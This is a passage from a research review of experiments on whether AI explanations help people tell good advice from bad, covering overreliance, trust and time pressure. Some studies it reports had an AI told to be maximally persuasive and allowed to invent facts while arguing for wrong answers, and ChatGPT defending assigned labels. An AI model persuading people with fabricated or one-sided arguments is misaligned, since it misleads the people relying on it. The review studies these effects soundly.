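| Used-car prices | −0.02 | −0.05 | +2.9 points |

In both experiments where accuracy rose, most of the gain came from people rejecting good advice less often (a negative f). This accounted for two-thirds of the gain on the law-school questions, where the AI was right 60% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time and r and f stayed the same, it would account for about 96%. People can gain this way only if they start out rejecting a lot of good advice, as the students did. Paramedics who already follow nearly every correct allergy warning have little room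 to improve here, so for them the value of a reason depends almost entirely on r, how much more often it leads them to reject wrong advice.

### Easy and hard decisions

Zhang and colleagues studied decisions that, unlike the mazes, are hard because more than one answer looks plausible. They had 200 online participants read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had counted most for and against its answer. Participants also classified some biographies without the AI, and the researchers treated a decision as harder the more these answers varied.

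The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. On the easy ones, people who saw the highlighting accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who did not. This advantage shrank as the decisions became harder, and on the hardest ones the highlighting may have led people to accept more wrong answers. The change with difficulty was statistically significant (p = .039). Accuracy showed a similar but weaker pattern that could be due to chance.

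Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can use an explanation to check the AI when they already have a good idea of the answer. Suppose a biography describes a psychologist who lectures at a university, and the AI has highlighted "university" and answered "professor". A reader who recognises the psychologist can see what went wrong. A reader who can't decide between "surgeon" and "physician" has no clear answer to compare with the AI's, and the highlighted words may persuade them to accept its choice.

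This limits how much highlighted words can help users with decisions beyond their ability, but they can still help in routine work. Zhang and colleagues mention people who supervise automated content moderation, which involves a great many decisions, most of them easy. A hospital pharmacist clearing a long list of alerts may be in a similar position. Even on the easy biographies, though, people who saw wrong advice from the AI, with or without highlighting, chose its wrong answer more often than people working alone.

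Reasons can also help someone who knows something that the AI does not. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, using an AI's predictions of who would default. In one experiment, explanations improved decisions by complementing the participants' private information, yet participants undervalued the explanations. The paramedic is in a similar position when the patient mentions that he takes aspirin every morning. From the bare warning, the paramedic can't tell whether the advisor has taken this into account. "The record lists an allergy to it" gives the basis for the warning, so the paramedic can compare it with what the man has just said.

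### Judgements without a correct answer

Many recommendations concern matters of opinion. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 72 experts and 156 community volunteers who were screening proposals for MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. The 48 proposals were real entries in a competition on health equity, and the screeners decided whether each should go through to the next round. They worked alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale.

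Some of the criteria were objective, meaning a screener could settle them from facts in the application, and others were subjective and called for personal judgement. Giving a rationale made no significant difference to whether screeners followed the AI on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, where screeners had less to check a rationale against, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave one. The effect was similar for experts and volunteers.

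The researchers also recorded mouse activity. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on its output were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to read. Those screeners may have examined the reasons and found fault with them. But clicking was not randomly assigned, so they may equally have disagreed from the start and looked for support.

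The rationales' effect on decision quality is less certain, because the team's account of it has changed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that screeners with either kind of AI support made better decisions than those without it, and that adding the rationale did not improve decisions further. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) quotes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In both versions, the rationale increased compliance but did not lead to better decisions than the bare recommendation. The versions differ on whether the rationale also cancelled the benefit of having AI support.

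According to Wright, the newer version also reports that screeners were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject when it came with a rationale, and so turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In a first round, rejecting a strong proposal is worse than advancing a weak one, because later judges can still reject the weak proposal but will never see the strong one. An overall accuracy score would not distinguish these two errors. The panel's verdict is also an opinion, and agreeing with it does not guarantee that a proposal would have succeeded.

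### Participants, stakes and error rates

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers with no special knowledge of the task. Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers. Professionals might benefit more from reasons because they can check claims that lay people have to take on trust, or they might benefit less because they already know the information the reasons contain. The experts in the proposal study responded to rationales much as the volunteers did. DHInsights, a digital-health publication, describes a 2026 study in which physicians and lay people judged images of skin conditions. Adding explanations from a language model did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. However, the physicians' confidence better predicted whether they were right, which could matter for deciding when to seek a second opinion.

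Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Cohen and colleagues paid 10 Israeli shekels for each correct answer, Zhang and colleagues paid a penny, and Mishra and colleagues paid everyone the same. People solving mazes accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned more, so a paramedic with a patient's life at stake might examine a reason more closely than these participants did. But the paramedic would also have other things to attend to, and none of these experiments gave people a second task.

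The AI was also wrong far more often than a useful advisor should be. Cohen and colleagues made it fail on 40% of the questions in the two experiments that compared groups, and it failed on roughly a quarter to a third in the others. Researchers need frequent errors to measure how people respond to them, but they exaggerate how many errors reasons can prevent. On the law-school questions, reasons raised error recovery by 20 percentage points. That would correct an extra 80 errors per 1,000 recommendations from an AI that is wrong 40% of the time, but only two from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, and people would still have 1,000 justifications to read. Even two may be too high an estimate, since people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

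Scoring decisions against a single correct answer can also count a deliberate choice as a mistake. Some of Chan's participants learned from the explanations that the AI was penalising borrowers who were female or not white. They became more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have made more profit. Measured by profit, those overrides were errors, but the lenders had used the reasons to reject advice they thought unfair.

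Finally, the experiments gave people time to read. Marusich and colleagues withheld the answer buttons until the explanation was complete, and Mishra and colleagues kept everyone on each listing for at least 20 seconds, with or without reasons. The full aspirin argument takes about 20 seconds to read, so these estimates of r and f apply to people who had time to finish it.

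## Experiments on trust, confidence and deliberation

Reasons can change a user's thinking even when they don't change the decision. A paramedic who would have withheld the aspirin anyway may feel surer after reading the full argument, and so not ask the man about his allergies. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, reasons made students more confident but no more accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar result from 28 people who predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

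### Time spent on the advice

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to study trust, but found that many participants had barely looked at the explanations. They analysed responses from 283 people who used a table of grades, debts and family background to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Each person made a first decision alone, saw the AI's prediction, and then made a final decision. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw how much each detail had counted towards it, shown as highlighting on the table, a bar chart or a written description.

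People took 54% as long over the second decision when the AI agreed with their first one as when it disagreed. The three explanation formats gave the same information, but compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text.

A paragraph takes longer to read than a highlighted table, so the extra time does not show that people thought harder. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the option the AI had advised against. Of those who saw that case, 87% did not follow the instruction. The AI had agreed with every one of them, so they had little reason to read on.

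Skimming did not make people less accurate. Those who took under two seconds over the final decision were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than twenty, probably because people spent longer on difficult cases. The danger is that the user and the AI may make the same mistake. When the AI agreed with someone's first decision, they changed it in only 0.68% of cases. Suppose the paramedic has misheard the man and believes he is allergic to aspirin. A warning based on another patient's record would seem to confirm this, and the paramedic would have little reason to read the details that could expose the mix-up.

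When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. The text and the bar chart made switching more likely, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. The text mainly swayed people with no previous experience of AI. They switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This finding comes from a subgroup in an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment would need to confirm it.

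### Giving up on "I don't know"

Part of deliberation is deciding whether one knows enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this decision, with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first four experiments they could choose whether to consult the model, and in the last its answer appeared automatically.

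The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the last three experiments, the researchers paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, paid for accuracy | With AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
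| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people who had the AI were correct 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who did not. Some of them must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI were also far more confident, at 75.9 on a 100-point scale compared with 29.6 for those without it.

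Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the third experiment, it reduced the number of questions on which they consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and raised the share they answered correctly from 11% to 16%. But they still declined to answer far too rarely. On these figures, people with the AI lost an average of about six cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without it.

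In these experiments, the researchers tested the effects of advice but did not compare answers with and without reasons. The results still suggest that a designer cannot keep users cautious just by leaving the reasons out. For example, a paramedic who does not know whether to give a drug can call a doctor, but a confident answer on the screen may remove the impulse to call. The strength of this effect with a good advisor is unknown, because Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the AI would get wrong.

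### Trust and responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations. They asked 200 online participants to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. About half also saw how much different features of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time. Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent they thought the AI was, and how far they held it responsible for the outcome.

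The researchers focused mainly on harmful switches, where someone gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. The explanations made the AI's reasoning seem clearer. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches (coefficient −0.255). But people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both went with more harmful switches (+0.428 together). Overall, greater clarity went with more harmful switches (+0.173 net).

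Clarity had almost the same net relationship (+0.174) with helpful switches, where someone gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one. People who found the AI clearer seem to have followed it more in general, without becoming better at choosing when to follow it.

The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not people's trust or sense of responsibility, which they measured only after the task. Someone who had often followed the AI might have rated it highly to justify doing so. The explanations correlated only weakly with trust (0.097) and with harmful switches (0.105), and in a sample of 200, correlations that small could easily be due to chance.

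Trust may also affect which reasons people look at. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who made more use of the AI's explanations trusted it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence trusted the AI less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust can therefore be a cause of checking as well as a result of it. Trust correlated only moderately with reliance (0.425) and accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice.

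Users may also judge reasons by whether they agree with the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on chains of reasoning with planted errors. Whether they agreed with the model's answer affected their trust more than anything else did, even when the reasoning was flawed, and people who agreed noticed fewer of the errors. This fits the finding that people spend less time on advice that matches their first decision.

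### Advisors that share the user's reasons

However, people do not always want an advisor that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who puts family first, one AI advisor recommended declining the promotion because being present is how a parent shows care. Another also recommended declining, but because it would leave the person free for a bigger offer later. A third recommended accepting because the extra money would help care for the children.

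Participants chose which advisor they would ask about a similar dilemma. The advisor that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision received 40% of the choices. The one that matched both their values and their decision received 31%, and the one that matched only their decision received 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative argued from values they hold. But when two advisors both recommended the decision that a participant's values favoured, whether their reasons also matched those values made no clear difference to the participant's choice.

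The preference disappeared when participants chose advisors for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. They refused all three advisors, choosing to use no AI, in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message, and 38% when it would act for them. People can therefore like an advisor's reasons and still be unwilling to let it decide for them. The study did not measure whether anyone reconsidered a dilemma after reading the opposing argument. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have chosen the third advisor because they agreed with its recommendation.

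### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues tested length more directly. In their second set of experiments, 179 people saw a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers also varied how certain the model sounded, pairing each length with each level of certainty.

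Confidence rose with each increase in explanation length, but the longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

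The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about accuracy that the explanations did not convey. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's probability, with "I am not sure" for low probabilities and "I am sure" for high ones.

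Most participants knew little about the exam questions, so they could not check much of what they read. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old. The long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so the experiments cannot show whether padding alone would raise confidence.

Newer evidence on length is indirect. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) compared conversational AI answers that varied in warmth and in how much they were adapted to the user's context. The adapted answers were 21 words longer, but length did not predict how much people's confidence changed. *Personalized to Persuade* acknowledges that this analysis cannot isolate the effect of length, because length changed along with the adaptation. A clean test would keep the reasons the same and vary only the number of words used to state them.

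### Advisors that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people learn to distrust a bad advisor. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, then received advice on five of them and could change their answers. The most informative of the four experiments had 420 students. On the first four questions with advice, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the student had originally answered correctly and with great confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

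Some students discussed each question with the AI for up to five minutes, while others saw only a recommendation. Some also received feedback after each question, telling them the true answer. The table shows how many students gave up a correct answer on the fifth question.

| Advice and feedback | AI right on the first four questions | AI wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
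| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare recommendation, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare recommendation, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed a previously accurate advisor much more than an inaccurate one. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no clear difference, because the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In both cases, conversation was more persuasive than a bare recommendation. Across all groups, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a bare recommendation.

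However, conversation increased students' acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. On the first four questions, among students who disagreed with the AI and got no feedback, conversation persuaded 81% when the AI argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 25% and 32% respectively for bare recommendations. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when people were 90% confident in their original answer, but only about one point when they were 50% confident. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' study of biographies found that explanations helped most on the easier decisions.

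People's ratings of the advisor did not always match their behaviour. In an earlier experiment with feedback, participants who had just seen the AI get four questions wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its answer to the final question, which they were unsure about. Participants in the last experiment also began with high trust. When the AI disagreed with them on the first question, 83% switched to its answer, compared with 50% for a human advisor. Trust in an AI with a mixed record then fell as people learned about its mistakes.

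In these conversations, the researchers told the AI to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to invent facts, whereas an aspirin advisor would normally try to get the answer right. Students could also ask the AI questions, which a fixed explanation does not allow. The comparison with bare recommendations therefore shows how persuasive a skilled arguer can be, and a few lines of honest reasons would probably persuade fewer people.

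### Persuasion or sensible trust

People may trust an AI more when it gives reasons because fluent reasons sway them whether or not the advice is good, or because they are responding sensibly to advice that is usually sound. The film questions were unusual, and someone who has mostly had good answers from AI could reasonably expect another.

A convincing reason is also evidence that a recommendation is right if such reasons are harder to produce for wrong recommendations. Suppose an advisor is right 90% of the time, and it gives a convincing reason for 90% of its right recommendations but only 60% of its wrong ones. Seeing a convincing reason should then raise the user's confidence from 90% to about 93%. If the advisor can write equally convincing reasons for right and wrong recommendations, seeing one should not raise the user's confidence.

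Some results suggest that people respond sensibly to AI advice. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people were more confident in a language model's answers when it was right than when it was wrong, regardless of what information they saw about its uncertainty. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants consulted the AI less when mistakes cost them money, and the students who received feedback learned to discount a bad advisor. But longer explanations raised confidence without helping people spot errors, and in Mishra and colleagues' study of used cars, reasons did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad.

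That last result is also consistent with users behaving sensibly, because it can be sensible to follow a usually reliable advisor even when they cannot check its advice. Reasons that reminded them of its reliability would increase reliance on right and wrong advice alike. To test whether this is the explanation or reasons simply sway people, researchers would need to vary the advisor's accuracy and the presence of reasons separately, and let users learn how accurate the advisor is. If users are sensible, reasons should increase reliance much less for an advisor they know to be poor than for one they know to be good, whereas the increase should be about the same for both if reasons simply sway people.

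The experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closest to this design, and its results give some support to both possibilities. Among students who received feedback, conversation increased the influence of the advisor that had been right by 42 percentage points (from 25% to 67%) and that of the advisor that had been wrong by 15 points (from 6% to 21%). The smaller increase looks like sensible caution, but the advisor that had been wrong also started from a much lower level, and the researchers' test, which compares odds, found no clear difference between the two increases. Students also had little reason to be persuaded at all by an advisor that had just failed four times out of four.

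The content of an explanation may determine how much it sways people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people were least likely to accept wrong answers when the explanation covered both the merits and the faults of the AI's answer. The long aspirin warning does a little of this by including the fact that aspirin lowers the risk of death, but it doesn't cover how the allergy entry could be mistaken.

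Ambulance crews rarely get the kind of feedback that made the students more careful. If the paramedic withholds aspirin because of a warning based on another patient's record, the man goes to hospital, receives a different drug and probably recovers. Unless someone there corrects the record and tells the crew, they will have no reason to trust the next warning less.

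## Experiments under time pressure

The experiments described so far let people finish reading before they answered. A smaller number of experiments added time pressure. People in a hurry usually relied more on the AI's advice, but the effect seems to depend a lot on whether they had already chosen an answer when the advice appeared. Only one of these experiments, a study of hotel reviews, varied both the time pressure and the AI's reasons.

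The oldest of these experiments is a 2020 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which participants rejected planted errors more often when they had longer to think. Later studies have also varied when the advice arrives.

### Prescribing medicine to aliens

Swaroop and colleagues published the most detailed of these experiments in 2024. They asked online participants to act as doctors and choose medicines for a series of sick aliens. The screen listed each alien's symptoms and a set of rules for treating it. In one example, the alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and had a migraine and brain fog. One rule was that brain fog meant low blood pressure, and another was that low blood pressure with a migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Vitamins also fitted the rules but accounted for fewer symptoms, so they were second best. The best medicine scored 1, the second best 0.5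 and any other 0.

A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. Each recommendation came with a one-line reason naming the intermediate symptom that led to the medicine (low blood pressure, in the example). Participants could check this reason quickly against the rules but, as in Fok and Weld's maze with three exits, they could confirm at most that tranquilizers were acceptable, not that they were better than vitamins.

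One group had no AI. An advice-first group saw the AI's recommendation and the reason for it together with the puzzle. A decide-first group answered without the AI, then saw the recommendation and reason and could change their answer. A mixed group was given one of these three arrangements at random for each alien.

The time pressure came from two timers on the screen. One counted down to the end of the shift. The other allowed 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then counted into negative numbers. Decide-first participants got another 20 seconds for their final answer. Nothing happened to participants who overran the 60 seconds.

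In the first experiment, 159 people each worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without the timers. Overreliance in the table is the share of the AI's second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed.

| Group | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
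|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 0.59 | 63 | 41 | – | – |
| Advice-first | 0.74 | 0.72 | 48 | 39 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Decide-first | 0.75 | 0.75 | 65 | 56 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.65 | 61 | 44 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Swaroop and colleagues predicted that the timers would increase overreliance in the advice-first group. Overreliance rose slightly, but the change could be due to chance (p = .13). However, they noticed that people who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared, so the "no timers" columns include many people who had already learned to hurry.

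A paramedic who answers warnings in two seconds on busy shifts might likewise carry the habit over to quiet ones. Researchers seldom look for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the system.

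For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues recruited 316 new people and gave each a single 20-minute shift, either with or without timers.

| Group | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice-first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
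| Decide-first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Without timers, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly on any measure. With timers, the advice-first group was faster than the other two and followed more of the AI's poor recommendations, but its accuracy was similar. Overreliance in that group was 18 points higher with timers than without (p = .008).

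Accuracy in the advice-first group was only three points lower with timers, for two reasons. The AI failed to recommend the best medicine in 40% of cases, so the extra overreliance meant following about seven more poor recommendations in every hundred cases. Half of the poor recommendations were also second-best medicines, which still earned half a point. The AI also helped more under time pressure, as advice-first participants outscored people without AI by 11 points without timers and by 23 points with them.

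### Whether the saved seconds were worth it

Swaroop and colleagues conclude that advice-first gives the better trade-off between accuracy and time under pressure. At the speeds in the table, an advice-first participant would earn about 22 points in a 20-minute shift and a decide-first participant about 17.

But that scoring does not penalize wrong prescriptions. Someone who accepted every recommendation after five seconds would have earned about 168 points and given 48 aliens a medicine that did not work. If wrong medicines do harm, the slower decide-first method could still be better. Under the rule for when reading is worthwhile, its 14 extra seconds would be justified only if the loss from each second were less than about 0.14, on a scale where the loss from a wrong decision is 100. This calculation also assumes that the two-percentage-point advantage in accuracy is real, and it could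 easily be due to chance.

People also differed consistently in how often they followed poor advice, which the averages don't show. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves on this measure. The half someone was in during the first ten minutes predicted their half in the last ten, with or without timers. Those who followed poor advice less often did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the other half never clearly beat both. This result is partly circular, since people who follow fewer bad recommendations will score higher. However, the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored only the last ten.

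In the mixed group, under the timers, heavier reliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to decide first. More careful participants did about equally well either way, and were faster with the advice first. An advisor might therefore slow down only heavier reliers. However, this result is exploratory and comes from roughly two dozen heavier reliers, and a real advisor would have trouble identifying such users. The researchers could identify them because they had planted the poor recommendations. None of the personality traits that Swaroop and colleagues measured significantly predicted who would over-rely, but a training course with planted errors might reveal it.

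Without timers, people in the mixed group, who saw advice only some of the time, followed poor advice-first recommendations more often than people who always got advice first, perhaps because they valued the help more when it was scarce. This difference disappeared with timers.

Neither experiment can show what the reasons contributed, because the recommendation and its reason always appeared together. A hurried participant who prescribed the wrong medicine may have found the reason convincing or read only the name of the medicine. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether the recommendation alone would have produced similar results. Each reason in their study was also a single short line that participants could check on the screen, so the findings may not apply to longer arguments.

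### The answer already in hand

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer spatial reasoning and count estimation problems before seeing the AI's suggestion, then give a final answer. They set separate time limits for the first answer and for weighing the suggestion.

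People followed the AI's advice less when they had less time to make the final decision after seeing it. The effect of the earlier time limit, before the advice appeared, depended on the task. Swaroop and colleagues correctly describe the results as mixed where they cover both limits, and as a fall in reliance where they cover only the later one.

The two studies may be compatible. Cao and colleagues found that people generally stuck to their first answers, and it takes time to be persuaded to change an answer. If time runs out early, people may simply keep the answer they have, which is their own in a decide-first arrangement and the AI's in an advice-first one. This would also be consistent with the estimation experiments by Lieder and colleagues, in which people moved less from their starting point when delay was penalized. However, overreliance in Swaroop and colleagues' decide-first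 group was somewhat higher with the timers, whereas this explanation would predict it to be lower. This may be because the timers hurried both stages, and a rushed first answer may be easier to give up.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the researchers told participants this.

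The system's verdict improved accuracy at all three speeds, and most when people had seen the faces only briefly. That seems sensible, since a two-second glance gives little reason to overrule a system that is right more than 90% of the time. But people with the system did worse than the system alone. They also did worse when the system was wrong, though each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, too few to measure overreliance reliably. In an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces, Hua and colleagues found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. They suspect that people were already too accurate alone for the system to help much.

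The system gave no reasons, and few would have helped, because the photographs had gone by the time the verdict appeared. People could only have checked a reason such as "the ears are a different shape" against their memory of a face they had seen for two seconds. The paramedic can have the same difficulty with a reason that arrives once the evidence is no longer visible, such as a comment on a heart tracing that has already scrolled off the screen.

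### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most participants in these studies were lay people, but *Stuck on Suggestions* tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The estimate matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour material to work. For one common method, the minimum is 25%.

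The experts first judged all the images without the AI. At least two weeks later they judged them again with the AI's estimate on the screen, along with the cells it had detected and some example images meant to explain the estimate. These reasons always accompanied the estimate, so this study cannot separate their effect from that of the advice either. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An expert could compare the marked cells with the tissue, but ten seconds was hardly enough to do so cell by cell.

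On average, the AI helped. Without it, the countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With it, the increase was only from 11.7 to 12.2. (The difference between those two increases could be due to chance.)

In 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7%, an expert first placed an image on the correct side of the 25% line, then moved it to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. The 560 judgements include those where the AI was right, so the rate was higher among judgements where it was wrong. In 29 cases, correct advice led an expert to correct a wrong judgement. Although the advice made estimates more accurate on average, it caused more errors than it corrected in decisions that depend only on the 25% line.

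Time pressure did not make the overturned judgements more common, with 19 among the 280 made under a countdown and 19 among the 280 made without one. They were off from the truth by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but with so few cases that difference may be due to chance.

There is better evidence that time pressure increased the influence of the AI's advice. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A second measure, how far experts moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, also rose significantly (from 0.48 to 0.54, p = .017). More experienced experts moved less.

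*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, reports almost the same reliance figures, apparently from the same 560 judgements, so it is not independent support. It adds that the experts felt about as confident with the countdown (3.63 out of 5) as without it (3.65), even though they relied more on the AI when the countdown was running.

No group judged the images twice without the AI, which weakens all of these results. Pathologists often disagree about such estimates, and the same expert may give a different answer two weeks later, so some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI's advice.

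### Reasons against a 30-second limit

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) comes closest to testing whether reasons still help when time is short. In the study, 302 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. Participants decided first, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers chose the 24 reviews so that the AI was wrong on half.

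Ninety-nine participants saw only the verdict. Another 102 also saw highlighting on the words that had counted towards each answer, and 101 saw an explanation of under 50 words by ChatGPT. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. In the first, each correct answer earned 50 cents. In the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen.

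Haduong and Smith recorded whether participants switched answers when they were wrong and the AI was right, and whether they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The table shows how the 30-second limit changed each measure, compared with the first payment scheme.

| What participants saw | Switching to correct advice | Holding firm against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Little change | Less often |
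| Verdict and highlighting | Less often | Less often |
| Verdict and ChatGPT's text | Less often | Less often |

Without the time limit, ChatGPT's text improved both measures over the verdict alone, but the limit cancelled that benefit. Highlighting made people less willing to accept correct advice even without the limit, and under the limit it also made them worse at resisting wrong advice. So neither kind of reason protected hurried people from the AI's errors. These results give some support to the invented example of the paramedic who skims the long aspirin argument and gets little from it.

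Haduong and Smith attribute the results to hurried people relying more on the AI. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". But under the time limit, people who saw reasons also accepted less of the correct advice, which greater reliance would not explain. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Rushing may have stopped them from using either the review or the reasons properly.

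The 30-second limit was tight for anyone who wanted to read everything. The reviews ran from 45 to 120 words, so at four words a second the longest would take the full 30 seconds, and ChatGPT's text could add another 12 seconds. Yet participants took only about 20 seconds per review under the limit, compared with about 30 without it. The visible timer apparently made them hurry more than the rules required.

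There are good reasons to be cautious about this study. The researchers told ChatGPT which label to defend, so it could argue for either label on the same review, and its reasons were often generic. One called a review deceptive because it praised the hotel too much and mentioned no downsides. A participant could confirm the praise and still not know whether the review was fake. The time limit might interfere less with the use of a reason like the allergy entry, which is more conclusive and quicker to check. Time pressure also significantly lowered accuracy overall, but the statistical models include no interaction between time pressure and explanation, so they do not test whether the limit lowered accuracy more for people who saw reasons than for people who did not.

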